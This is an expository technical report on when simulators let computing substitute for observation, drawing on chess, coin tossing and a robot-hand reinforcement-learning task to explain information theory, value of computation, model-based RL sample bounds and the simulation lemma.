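# Simulators, Known Rules and the Substitution of Computing for Observation

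## When a decision lacks information and when it lacks computing

A simulator is any program that takes the state of a system and an action and returns what happens next. Chess programs contain simulators, robotics laboratories train robots in them, and weather services use them to make forecasts. People build simulators to learn what an action would lead to without taking it, and a fast computer can do far more trial and error in a simulator than anyone could do in the real world. How much this helps with a decision depends on why the decision is hard. The decider may be missing a fact that matters, or may have all the facts but not yet have worked out what follows from them.

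### Three problems

A chess player looking for the best move can see every piece, the rules fix every legal continuation, and chance plays no part. In 1913 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo proved that in such a game either one side can force a win or both sides can force at least a draw. In principle anyone can find out which is true of chess, and find the best move, by labelling every final position as a win, a loss or a draw and then working backwards, giving each earlier position the best label that the player to move can reach. In practice the calculation is too long. With about a thousand possibilities for each pair of moves and forty pairs in a typical game, there are about 10^120 games. A program need not play them all out, because the same position turns up in many games and needs evaluating only once, but *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) still puts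 perfect play on the ordinary board at something like 10^60 steps. A machine doing 10^18 steps a second would need more than 10^24 times the age of the universe.

No calculation can show whether a coin that nobody has tossed favours heads. Someone has to toss it, and finding out can take many tosses. If 100 tosses give 58 heads, the coin may still be fair, because a fair coin gives at least 58 heads in about 7 of every 100 such trials. Halving the uncertainty about the bias takes four times as many tosses.

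The third problem is to teach a robot hand to turn a cube. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) at OpenAI used a five-fingered hand whose 20 motors pull on 40 tendons. The hand has to turn a cube lying on its palm to a target orientation without dropping it, and it gets a new target each time it succeeds. Some of the difficulty resembles that of chess, because the laws of mechanics have been known for centuries but working out which sequence of finger movements leaves the cube in the right orientation takes an enormous calculation. The rest resembles that of the coin, because nobody can deduce how slippery this cube is or how much slack these tendons have.

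### The unlimited-computer test

A problem is computation-limited if nobody has worked out the answer, but a computer with unlimited speed and memory could do so from the data the decider already holds. It is information-limited if even that computer would fail because nobody has observed the facts that settle the answer.

For the chess position, the unlimited computer runs the backward calculation and finds the move. For the coin, it can use the 100 tosses to compute exactly how well each possible bias fits the record and which bet is best on that evidence, but an ordinary laptop can do that too. Neither result answers the original question, which was about the coin itself.

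In *Logical Induction*, a paper on reasoning with limited computing, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) illustrate the same distinction with a computer whose program you know but whose output you don't. If the output depends on a coin toss you did not see, you have to look at the coin. If the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, you can find the answer by thinking alone. They call ignorance of the toss empirical uncertainty and ignorance of the digit logical uncertainty.

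Ordinary probability theory cannot represent logical uncertainty. If the digit is a 7, then "the digit is a 7" follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does, and the laws of probability make a consequence at least as probable as whatever implies it. A reasoner who followed those laws perfectly would therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Textbook probability thus assumes unlimited computing, an assumption called logical omniscience in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) and elsewhere. Real reasoners fall short of it in physics as well as in arithmetic. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of someone who has the true physics and initial conditions but can still infer their consequences only very roughly.

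Garrabrant and colleagues note that most practical problems mix both kinds of uncertainty, and the robot hand is a clear example. A computer with unlimited power, given the laws of mechanics and the hand's design drawings, would still need the friction of the block. If it also had the friction and every other physical quantity that matters, only calculation would remain, though far more than any real machine could finish.

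Up to a point, extra computing can also make up for missing information, and extra information for missing computing. *Computational Sample Complexity* (Decatur, Goldreich and Ron, 1999) describes programs that learn a rule from examples. With unlimited time, a program needs only a little information, but with limited time it sometimes seems to need more. Similarly, a chess student can avoid a great deal of calculation by reading old grandmaster games, although an unlimited computer could work out everything they teach about the best move from the rules alone. More information is not always enough, however. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an unlimited computer could learn some families of rules that no fast program can learn from any number of examples.

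### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Most work on simulators uses the terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a score.

The *state* is everything about the present that affects the future. For the hand, Andrychowicz and colleagues describe it with 60 numbers, which give the angles and velocities of the joints and the position, rotation and velocities of the block. In chess, the state includes the arrangement of the pieces, whether each player may still castle, how often the position has occurred before, and how many moves have passed without a capture or pawn move.

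An *action* is something the decider can do in a state, such as a legal move. For the hand, it is a set of 20 target joint angles, each with 11 possible settings, so there are about 7 × 10^20 possible actions at each step. The hand acts once every 80 milliseconds.

A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action in each state. With this many states nobody can write the rule out as a list, so researchers usually use a *neural network*, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights. A training program changes the weights in small steps to improve the outputs. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that uses such a network and learns board games by playing itself. The network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate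 of the final result.

The *reward* is the score for a step. In chess it is 0 until the game ends, then +1, 0 or −1. For the hand, it is the angle by which the step brings the block closer to its target, d_t − d_{t+1}, where d_t is the angle in radians between block and target at step t. These differences in angle add up to the total angle gained, so rocking the block back and forth adds almost nothing. The hand also gets 5 for bringing the block within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the target and loses 20 for dropping it.

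Rewards arrive at different times, and the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, weighs them against one another. A policy's value is the expected sum

r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …

A small γ makes the agent favor immediate rewards, and a γ close to 1 gives weight to distant ones, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) interprets 1 − γ as the chance at each step that the process ends for good and no more reward comes. The process then lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average, which is the *effective horizon*, roughly how many steps ahead matter to a decision. For the hand, γ is 0.998, so the effective horizon is 500 steps, or 40 seconds. In training the hand gets at most 8 seconds per target, so 40 seconds covers at least five targets. If the hand drops the block, it loses the 20 points and also all the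 targets it would have gone on to reach.

These terms allow an exact statement of what it means for an answer to follow from what the decider already knows. Write P(s′|s,a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s,a) for the reward. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, set out the classical result for problems with finitely many states and actions: P, r and γ between them determine the value Q\*(s,a) of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It is the only solution of the equation

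Q\*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q\*(s′,a′) ],

where E is the average over the next state s′. Choosing the action with the highest Q\* in every state is then an optimal policy. A program can find Q\* by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side again and again, and each pass shrinks the largest error at least by the factor γ.

Researchers call this calculation planning, and it uses no observations. With γ = 0.998, cutting the error to a thousandth of its initial value takes about 3,450 passes, however many states there are. But every pass has to visit every state, and if each of the hand's 60 numbers could take only ten values, there would be 10^60 states.

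A reinforcement learner, by contrast, tries actions, records what follows and shifts its policy towards whatever earned more. It needs samples of what actions lead to, not a table of P. The samples may be observations, meaning data from the real system, or they may come from a simulator. In theoretical work, Chen and colleagues define a simulator as something that accepts any state and any action, any number of times, and returns a next state drawn from the true P. A robot in the real world can only try an action in the state it happens to be in. Running a policy forward in a simulator produces a *rollout*, a sequence of states and actions that never took place. Simulators are useful in practice because collecting enough real samples can take too long. Andrychowicz and colleagues point out that the learning methods they use need millions of samples, and a single million 80-millisecond steps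 would take the physical hand 22 hours without a pause.

### What a simulator must supply

Before rollouts can replace experience, the simulator has to specify how states change, the starting state, a score for each outcome, and the behaviour of any other agents. If one of these is wrong, the learner becomes good at a problem that differs from the real one.

All four are known in chess: the starting position, the position that follows each move, when a game is over, and who has won. Silver and colleagues give AlphaZero the rules to determine these. A program that applies the rules of chess implements the game itself, not an approximation of it, and this report calls such a simulator *exact rules*.

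The rules of chess do not determine how an opponent will play. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, handles this with minimax, which chooses moves on the assumption that the opponent will always find the reply that is worst for the program. Because one side's gain in chess is the other's loss, a result secured against the best replies is safe against all others, so there is no need to observe the actual opponent. AlphaZero similarly chooses the moves for both players with one search. Minimax does not give the best way to beat a particular person, because that depends on her habits, such as whether she tends to fall for a certain trap. A rival can learn those habits only from her games.

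The hand's simulator is an *engineered* one, which people wrote from physical laws and measured parameters, and it supplies some of the four things only roughly:

- **How states change.** This is where it is weakest. The program applies a turning force directly to each joint, whereas the real hand pulls on tendons, and it treats fingers and block as rigid, whereas real contact surfaces give a little. To bring it closer to the real hand, Andrychowicz and colleagues recorded a few minutes of finger movement and adjusted 264 parameters, such as damping, stiffness and friction, until the simulated joints ended up near the recorded ones after a second of the same commands. They still call the result a rough approximation and expect a "reality gap", a loss of performance when a policy moves from the simulator to the real hand.
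- **The starting state.** The simulator puts the block on the palm in a random orientation and then makes 100 random movements. That gives a plausible spread of starting states. Where the real block lies at a given moment is something that cameras or motion sensors have to estimate, with some error.
- **The score.** The designers chose the reward themselves, so the simulator computes it exactly. On the real hand somebody has to measure the block's angle first.
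- **Other agents.** There are none, because the hand works alone in a cage. A robot that passed the block to a person would need a model of that person.

The difference between what a simulator predicts and what the real system does is its *model error*. Designers who cannot remove the error sometimes train the program across a range of values for the properties they are unsure of. Andrychowicz and colleagues varied the simulated friction between training episodes, from 0.7 to 1.3 times its normal value. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), which has a newer version of the task with a 7-centimetre cube and a cheaper hand, also varies the cube's mass and friction. Such a range reflects how little anyone knows about the particular cube, and only measurement can narrow it.

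A simulator of the untossed coin would be the easiest of the three to write and the least useful. The programmer would have to type in the probability of heads, and a billion simulated tosses would only return that number. The robot hand's simulator is more useful because people already know most of the mechanics, and a few minutes of recordings fill in part of the rest. It can then produce as many rollouts as the computers have time for. Whether those rollouts are as useful as handling a real block depends on how good the model is and how far ahead the policy has to look. The same issue applies to a *world model*, a simulator learned from observations instead of written by hand, except that those observations must be collected first. For all of these systems, the question is how far an accurate model lets computing replace observation.

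## What theory says computing can add to information already held

In his 1913 paper on chess, Zermelo asked whether mathematics can define the value of any position, and the best move in it, without appealing to subjective notions such as a perfect player. He gave no advice on how to play. Schwalbe and Walker (1997) translated the paper in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* and pointed out that Zermelo reasoned about sets of possible continuations. He never calculated backward from final positions, though many authors credit him with that method.

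The rules of chess determine the result of best play from every position. Calculating those results backward from the final positions requires only the rules, and the calculation must end because chess has finitely many positions.

Zermelo was more interested in how long a forced win can take, and he claimed that it never takes more moves than there are positions. He reasoned that a longer game would repeat some position, and White could have won sooner by playing at its first appearance the move he played at its second. Dénes König objected that Black might not play the same way each time. In 1928–29 the Hungarian mathematician László Kalmár repaired the argument by proving that a player who can force a win can also force one without repeating a position.

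The result requires two players with opposed interests, no chance, and a board that both can see. Dice matter less than hidden cards, because the rules of a dice game give the odds and so still determine the expected result of best play. With hidden cards, a player also has to reason about the opponent's cards and betting.

### What processing cannot do

Claude Shannon's information theory has a measure for what someone still doesn't know. The *entropy* H(Y) of an unknown Y is the average of −log₂ of the probability of whatever turns out to be true. It is 1 bit for a fair yes-or-no question and 0 for a certainty. H(Y|X) is the average entropy that remains after learning X, and the drop is the *mutual information* between the two:

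I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

If X is a chess position together with the rules, and Y is the result of perfect play from it, then the conditional entropy H(Y|X) is zero because X determines Y. This measure leaves out the computing needed to get from X to Y. A beginner who has just read the rule book doesn't know who is winning, but needs only computing to work it out, with no further facts about the world.

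The *data processing inequality* extends this to every other problem. For any function t,

I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

No method of processing the data can produce more information about Y than the data contained. Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of fair coins and coins that land heads 90% of the time, and someone draws one and tosses it once. Before the toss, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which kind of coin it is. The toss removes about 0.147 bits of it on average, and no analysis of the result can remove more. The inequality also covers programs that use random numbers, as long as those numbers have nothing to do with Y.

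A simulator's rollouts depend only on what its builders put in and on random numbers, so they contain no more information about the friction of a particular cube than the builders had. The same is true of synthetic data, the training examples that programs generate.

When the inequality is applied to a simulator, X has to include everything that went into the simulator. An engineered simulator of a robot hand contains the laws of mechanics, which rest on centuries of observations, as well as a few minutes of recordings from the hand. A policy that starts with no information can therefore get a great deal of real information from the simulator, but no more than the builders put into it.

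### Usable information

Shannon's measure treats an encrypted message and its plain text as equally informative, provided that unlimited computing could turn one into the other. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that tells them apart. They begin with a set V of models that the predictor is able to use. V could be all linear functions, or all neural networks of a certain design. Each model f takes an input x and gives a probability to every possible y, and its loss is −log f[x](y), which is small when it gave high probability to the truth. Then

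H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average loss that any model in V achieves when it sees X,

H_V(Y) = the lowest average loss that any model in V achieves with no input,

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

The last quantity, the *predictive V-information*, measures how much X helps this class of predictors. It equals Shannon's mutual information if V contains every possible function. Xu and colleagues also require that a model in V can always ignore its input, so extra data never makes the best prediction worse and I_V is never negative.

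The main example is a set of messages intercepted from an opponent. Suppose the opponent is equally likely to attack from the north or the south, and the message gives the direction but is encrypted with RSA, a cipher that anyone who knows the public key could break with enough computing. Let V be a class of programs that can interpret ordinary language but cannot break ciphers. Their uncertainty about the direction is 1 bit without the message and still about 1 bit with it, so the usable information I_V is about 0. Once someone breaks the cipher, the same programs can get the direction from the decrypted message, and I_V rises to about 1 bit. Shannon's information is 1 bit both before and after decryption.

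Researchers disagree about whether computation can violate the data processing inequality. Xu and colleagues say that computation can create usable information and that this invalidates the inequality. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, also call this a violation. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, say that nothing is violated, because processing only makes existing information more usable.

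The disagreement is mostly about the meaning of "information". The inequality is a theorem about I, and breaking the cipher doesn't change I. The corresponding claim about I_V can fail, but only when the processing does work that the models in V can't do. If V also contained every model that first breaks the cipher and then reads the message, decrypting in advance would not increase I_V.

However X is processed, a predictor's average loss cannot fall below H(Y|X), the uncertainty that would remain even with unlimited computing. Computing creates usable information by bringing a limited predictor closer to this minimum, but it creates no information in the stricter sense of lowering the minimum itself. For the chess position the minimum is zero. For the coin from the bag, after one toss, it is about 0.853 bits, which a predictor can reach with a pocket calculator.

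Computing can in principle break some ciphers but not others. If the sender scrambles a message with a random key that is as long as the message and used only once, the intercepted text contains no information about what the message says, so even an unlimited computer couldn't recover it. Someone would have to steal the key, which is a form of observation. With RSA, the secret key can be calculated from the public one, so a codebreaker could in principle compute it instead of stealing it, though the calculation is very long.

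The amount of usable information can also depend on the direction of prediction. Modern cryptography assumes that some functions h are easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Xu and colleagues point out that, for a predictor with ordinary computing power, x then provides far more usable information about h(x) than h(x) does about x. Simulators typically run in the easy direction, from causes to effects. A researcher can pick many causes, compute their effects, and train a network on the pairs to guess the cause from the effect. The pairs contain only information that was already in the simulator, but they may make it usable to a network that could never have worked backwards without them. By assumption this method fails for a good cipher, so how often it works is an empirical question.

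Published figures for V-information are estimates from trained neural networks, because nobody can be sure of finding the best model among all networks of a given design. Zhang and colleagues studied a dataset where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The full sentence pairs gave a language model 0.969 bits of usable information about the answer. The words shared by the two sentences gave 0.289 bits on their own, which suggests that a model can do fairly well on this dataset without understanding much.

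### When to look and when to think

Not every bit is worth having. In 1966 Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, defined the *value of information* as the improvement in the expected result of a decision from learning something before making it. If U is the payoff, a the action and x what the decider might learn, then

VOI = E_x[ max over a of E(U|a,x) ] − max over a of E(U|a).

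The first term is the average payoff of someone who sees x before choosing, and the second is the payoff of someone who chooses without seeing it. Suppose a bet on the coin from the bag pays $10 on heads and loses $20 on tails. Heads has a 70% chance overall, so the bet is worth $1 on average and a sensible person would take it. If she knew which kind of coin it was, she would refuse the bet with a fair coin and take it with a biased one, gaining $7 on average with the biased coin and $3.50 over both cases. Knowing the kind of coin is therefore worth $2.50. One trial toss is worth $0.90, because she would take the bet after heads and refuse it after tails. If the bet lost only $10 on tails, knowing the kind of coin would be worth nothing, because refusing would not be better than accepting with either kind.

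Thinking can be valued in the same way. *Reflection and action under scarce resources* credits the statistician I. J. Good with introducing this approach in 1968, to control search in game-playing programs. Good had earlier distinguished two kinds of rationality, one that follows the axioms of decision theory however much reasoning that requires, and one that takes into account the time and effort of reasoning. The first kind assumes logical omniscience, so computing has no value under it.

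Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned the idea into working algorithms. Suppose a program's best move so far has an estimated value of α, and it could spend some time looking further into another move. Let p(x) be the probability density of its estimate for that other move after the extra work. The *value of computation* is then

VOC = ∫ from α to ∞ of (x − α) p(x) dx − cost of the computation.

Only values above α count, because the program would otherwise stick with the move it already prefers. Say the preferred move has an expected score of 0.60 and the other has 0.50. A calculation that would raise the second to 0.80 with probability 0.2, and otherwise lower it to 0.425, has a benefit of 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04. It is worth doing if the time it takes costs less than 0.04. A calculation that could never lift the second move above 0.59 has no benefit, however much it might teach the program about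 that move. (A calculation about the preferred move is useful if it might drop that move below its nearest rival.)

At each point, the program therefore does whichever computation has the highest value after deducting for the time it takes. When no computation has a positive net value, it stops and plays the move that currently looks best.

In *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, Russell tested a version of this rule on the board game Othello against a program that used alpha-beta search, the standard method, which looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice. Both programs used the same formula for judging positions. Against a six-move search, Russell's program won six games and lost two while examining 76,371 positions to its opponent's 4,640,323, about a sixtieth as many. Eight games are too few to show that it was the stronger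 player, since one of two equal players would win at least six of eight about one time in seven, but Russell had tuned it only to play at least as well. The saving in time is less clear than the saving in positions, because choosing which position to examine also takes computing.

The rule values each computation as if it were the last before the program moves, an assumption that Russell and Wefald themselves show to be untenable in general in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989). Two calculations may change the move together when neither would alone, and a program that looks only one step ahead then does neither. Their 1991 definition deals with this by counting the gain from a computation and the best sequence of computations that could follow it, minus the loss from the time they all take. Working that out can take more computing than the original problem.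 In *Learning to select computations* (2017), Lieder, Callaway and colleagues approximate it using the fact that a computation's value lies between its one-step value and the value of perfect information, since even a finished calculation cannot be worth more than being told the answer.

A decision-maker can compare the net value of the best available observation with that of the best available calculation and choose the option with the higher value. In chess against a perfect opponent, the best observation is worth nothing unless it saves calculation. In the coin bet, further calculation is worth nothing once the bettor has done the arithmetic. For the robot hand, both observation and calculation are worth something for a long time, and which is better depends largely on the time and other resources each requires.

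### Three sources of a learner's error

A program that learns from examples can fall short in more than one way, and it matters which, because more computing does not cure all of them. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the excess error of a learner, meaning how much worse it does than the best possible predictor, into three parts:

E = E_app + E_est + E_opt

- **Approximation error** (E_app) is there because the learner can only choose from some family of functions, and even the best function in the family may be worse than the best possible one.
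- **Estimation error** (E_est) is there because the learner has only n examples, and the function that fits them best is usually not the one that would do best on new cases.
- **Optimisation error** (E_opt) is there because the training program stops before it finds the function that fits the examples best.

More computing reduces optimisation error. It also allows a larger family, which lowers approximation error but tends to raise estimation error. Reducing estimation error within a given family takes more examples. For a simple family with d adjustable weights and n examples, Bottou and Bousquet bound this error by a constant times √(d/n), so halving the bound takes four times as many examples, as with the coin in the previous section.

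Bottou and Bousquet call a learning problem small-scale if it is limited by the number of examples and large-scale if it is limited by computing time. In the small-scale case, the program can train until optimisation error is negligible, and further training gains nothing. In the large-scale case, it does not have time to use all the examples, and optimising less precisely can give better results. Ordinary gradient descent uses every example for each adjustment of the weights, while stochastic gradient descent uses one chosen at random. The stochastic method is much worse at finding the exact best fit, but in their analysis it reaches a given error on new cases sooner, because the examples are only a rough guide to new cases and fitting them very precisely wastes time.

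A simulator can turn a problem limited by data into one limited only by computing time. No computer can raise the limit on how many examples the real world supplies, but when the examples come from exact rules, as in chess, a program can make as many as it has time for.

A made-up formula shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that a learner's loss is

loss = 1/√n + 1/√C,

where n is the number of observations and C the number of units of computing. This is an illustration, not a law. Real learners can trade the two against each other to some extent, and the exponents vary from problem to problem. With n = 100 and C = 1,000,000, the first term is 0.1 and the second is 0.001.

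| Change | Loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1010 | – |
| Twice the computing | 0.1007 | 0.0003 |
| Unlimited computing | 0.1000 | 0.0010 |
| Three more observations | 0.0995 | 0.0015 |
| Twice the observations | 0.0717 | 0.0293 |
| Exact simulator | 0.0010 | 0.1000 |

Doubling the observations reduces the loss a hundred times as much as doubling the computing, and three more observations reduce it more than an infinitely fast computer would. An exact simulator removes the first term, which lowers the loss to 0.001. After that, only more computing can reduce the loss, and each doubling removes about 29% of what remains.

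Even without a simulator, a learner should not always spend its next dollar on observations. At this point one more observation saves about a million times as much as one more unit of computing. If it also costs a million times as much, the two are equally good buys, and the learner already has the right mix. Computing can be worth buying even when a problem is almost entirely information-limited, meaning that unlimited computing would barely help, because observations are so expensive.

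Most simulators of physical things are approximate. In the same formula, an approximate simulator would replace 1/√n with a fixed model error that more computing cannot reduce. If that error were 0.02, the simulator would be far more accurate than 100 observations but less accurate than any number above 2,500. A world model's error also depends on how many observations it learned from.

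## What theory says about learning a model from observations

A learned model contains errors because it comes from a limited number of observations. Theorists have worked out how fast these errors shrink as observations accumulate, and how much they can reduce the performance of a policy that relies on the model. The most complete results cover problems with finitely many states and actions, where the model is a table of the probabilities P(s′|s,a).

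### The plug-in approach

Suppose a factory machine can be new, worn or broken, and its owner can either run it or service it. She wants a policy for when to do which, but she doesn't know how quickly the machine wears out. The *plug-in approach* is the most obvious way to find one. She observes every combination of state and action n times and writes down which state follows. If 3 of 20 runs of a worn machine ended in a breakdown, she enters 0.15 for that transition. In general,

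P̂(s′|s,a) = (number of times s′ followed s and a) / n,

where the hat marks an estimate. Once all six combinations have their row, a computer works out the best policy for the estimated table as if the table were true, for example by applying the equation for Q\* again and again. The owner then uses that policy on the real machine.

Trying each of A actions n times in each of S states takes S·A·n observations. Planning is a separate computation on the table estimated from those observations. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (Agarwal, Kakade and Yang, 2020) proves that any planning program can be used, provided it finds a nearly optimal policy for the estimated table.

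Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, give the sharpest guarantee for the method so far. They assume that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the learner knows the rewards in advance. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy is worth at most

η = 37·√( log(16SA/δ) / ((1−γ)³n) )

less than the best possible policy, whatever the starting state. Here log is the natural logarithm and δ is the chance that an unlucky set of observations spoils the result.

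The effective horizon 1/(1−γ) has the largest influence on n. If it grows tenfold, n has to grow a thousandfold to keep η the same. But the most any policy can earn is also 1/(1−γ), so keeping η at the same percentage of that maximum takes only ten times as many observations.

A rough calculation shows where the third power of the effective horizon, H, comes from. At each step the planner relies on an average of next-state values over n samples, with a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is the spread of those values. The squares of the spreads over H steps add up to the variance of the total reward, which is at most about H². The spread can therefore be large at a few steps or small at many, and the errors add up to at most about √(H³/n). If σ could be as large as H at every step, they could add up to H²/√n.

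Planning can stop once a policy comes within 1/((1−γ)n) of the best score in the estimated model, because the guarantee covers every such policy. Further planning, even on a faster computer, raises the score in the estimated model without improving the guarantee for the real system. Halving η takes four times as many observations, as it did for the coin.

### Whether a cleverer method could do better

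A better method might conceivably get more out of the same observations. Zurek and Chen limit this possibility with a lower bound. For any S ≥ 2, any A ≥ 3 and any γ of at least ½, they construct a family of problems that differ only slightly from one another, so that a learner has to observe a great deal to find out which one it faces. Any method that comes within ε/27 of the best policy on all of them, with probability at least 1 − δ, needs at least

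(SA/96) · log(SA/8δ) / ((1−γ)³ε²)

observations in total. This formula and the guarantee depend on S, A, γ and the accuracy in the same way, so no method can beat the plug-in approach by more than a constant factor on the hardest problems.

That constant is very large. For a problem with 100 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, and a target policy within 0.1 of the best (1% of the maximum value of 10), the guarantee requires about 1.7 billion observations of each state-action combination. The lower bound requires an average of about 11. At the robot hand's rate of one step every 80 milliseconds, collecting the observations would take roughly 4,400 years for the guarantee and 15 minutes for the lower bound. The theorems establish how the required number grows, but a designer has to find the number itself by experiment.

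The lower bound also assumes that the learner fixes in advance how often to observe each combination. An adaptive learner can use early results to concentrate on the combinations that still seem uncertain. Zurek and Chen list a 2020 lower bound by Feng and colleagues that also covers adaptive learners. It depends on S, A, the horizon and the accuracy in the same way, and only its logarithm is smaller. Adaptive choice can therefore save many observations on an easy problem but few on the hardest ones.

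### Good decisions from a bad table

A table of transition probabilities for 100 states and 10 actions has 100,000 entries, or S²A in general. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the plug-in approach can find a good policy from fewer observations than it takes to estimate this table accurately. *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2020) lowers the threshold to about SA/(1−γ), ignoring logarithms, which is 10,000 observations in this example if γ = 0.9. Below that number, no method can be sure to find a policy that beats guessing.

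The planner needs so few samples because, for each combination, it uses only the average value of the next state, not each entry separately. Twenty samples can give a fair estimate of an average over a hundred possible states, even though they leave at least eighty of the entries at zero.

Most of the difficulty in the proofs comes from a gap in this argument. The planner chooses its policy using the same samples that it uses to judge the policy, so it tends to favor actions whose samples were lucky. In the machine example, a service that worked in all 20 trials looks perfect even if it fails one time in ten. Agarwal and colleagues address this by changing the estimated problem so that the samples from one state no longer affect it. The values in the changed problem cannot depend on luck in those samples, so the ordinary statistics of averages apply. The rest of the proof shows that the change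 makes little difference. Zurek and Chen refine this argument to remove the last unnecessary logarithms.

### When the learner cannot choose what to observe

Everything so far assumes that the learner can put the system into any state any number of times. That is realistic for a computer program and sometimes for a laboratory. Chen and colleagues distinguish this setting from two harder ones.

In *online* learning, the learner has to reach a state before it can try anything there, and it collects rewards as it learns. It has to divide its time between using what it knows and finding out more. *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes one solution, an algorithm called R-MAX. Until the learner has tried an action in a given state often enough, its model treats that action as earning the highest possible reward forever. Planning with this model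 leads the learner to unexplored parts of the problem, where it either finds high rewards or collects the missing data.

In *offline* learning, the learner cannot add to the existing data. A hospital might have records of which treatment each patient received and what happened next. If doctors never gave a certain drug to patients over 80, no analysis of the records alone can show how those patients would have responded. Luo and colleagues illustrate this with a two-term error bound. One term grows with the model's error on the data, and the other with the difference between the new policy and the one that produced the data. More records of the old policy reduce only the first term.

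Chen and colleagues report that methods that build a model and then plan in it are statistically optimal in all three settings. Several popular methods that learn values directly without a model, including the standard versions of Q-learning, are not, though they need less memory.

### What a wrong model can cost

The guarantees above cover errors from random sampling. A model can also be wrong because someone simplified it or a neural network fitted it badly. The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in a paper on exploration, covers errors from any source. It bounds the difference between a policy's value V in the real system and its value V̂ in the model.

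The lemma measures the model's errors one step at a time. The reward error ε_R is the most by which the model gets any reward wrong. The transition error ε_T is the most by which the model's next-state probabilities differ from the true ones, added up over all next states. If the model gives a breakdown a probability of 0.15 and the truth is 0.145, the breakdown entry is 0.005 too high and the others together are 0.005 too low, so ε_T is 0.01. The share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place is therefore ε_T/2. With rewards between 0 and 1, the usual form of the lemma is

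|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²).

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this is needlessly pessimistic. The usual proof assumes that the model can misplace a fresh ε_T/2 of the probability at every step. After enough steps it will have misplaced more than all of it, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr instead keep track of the overlap, the share of probability on which model and reality still agree. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of the overlap, so at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t remains after t steps. Even if the model is as wrong as possible about everything outside the overlap, the result is

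|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_T/2)).

Nobody can improve this bound without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches it exactly. The real system always stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. In the model, each step has a probability of ε_T/2 of moving the system to a second state, which gives no reward and has no exit. The model's error has the same effect as a smaller discount factor, because discounting is equivalent to giving the process a fixed chance of ending at each step.

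For γ = 0.99 the maximum value is 100. With a perfect reward model (ε_R = 0), the two versions give:

| ε_T | Older lemma | Tight bound | Most that planning in the model can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.95 | 4.7 | 9.4 |
| 0.01 | 49.5 | 33.1 | 66.2 |
| 0.1 | 495 | 83.2 | 100 |

For small errors the two bounds nearly agree, and Lobel and Parr prove that the older lemma is the best linear approximation to theirs. At ε_T = 0.1 the older lemma allows an error of 495, though the maximum value is 100. At ε_T = 0.01 the model misplaces half a percent of the probability per step, yet its value estimates can be off by about a third of the maximum.

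The last column bounds how much worse a policy optimised inside the model can be than the truly best policy. The lemma compares one policy's value in the model with its real value, so it has to be applied to both policies. Suppose the bound is 4.7 and the best policy is really worth 80. That policy scores at least 75.3 in the model, so the policy that scores highest in the model must also score at least 75.3 there. Its real value is at most 4.7 lower, so it is really worth at least 70.6. The loss is therefore at most twice the bound. The last row shows 100, the whole scale, because twice 83.2 would exceed it.

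This doubling lets an optimiser benefit from the model's mistakes, which is the theoretical basis of model exploitation. Reaching the limit would take an unusually unlucky combination of errors, in which the model underrates the best policy and overrates a bad one, each by as much as possible.

### How fast errors compound

A model that predicts many steps ahead feeds each prediction into the next, so early mistakes affect all later predictions. Researchers disagree about how bad this *compounding error* is. Luo and colleagues describe the loss as growing quadratically with the effective horizon, and say this is why some researchers run learned models for fewer than ten steps at a time. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, describes the growth as linear and adds that this is the best one can hope for in general.

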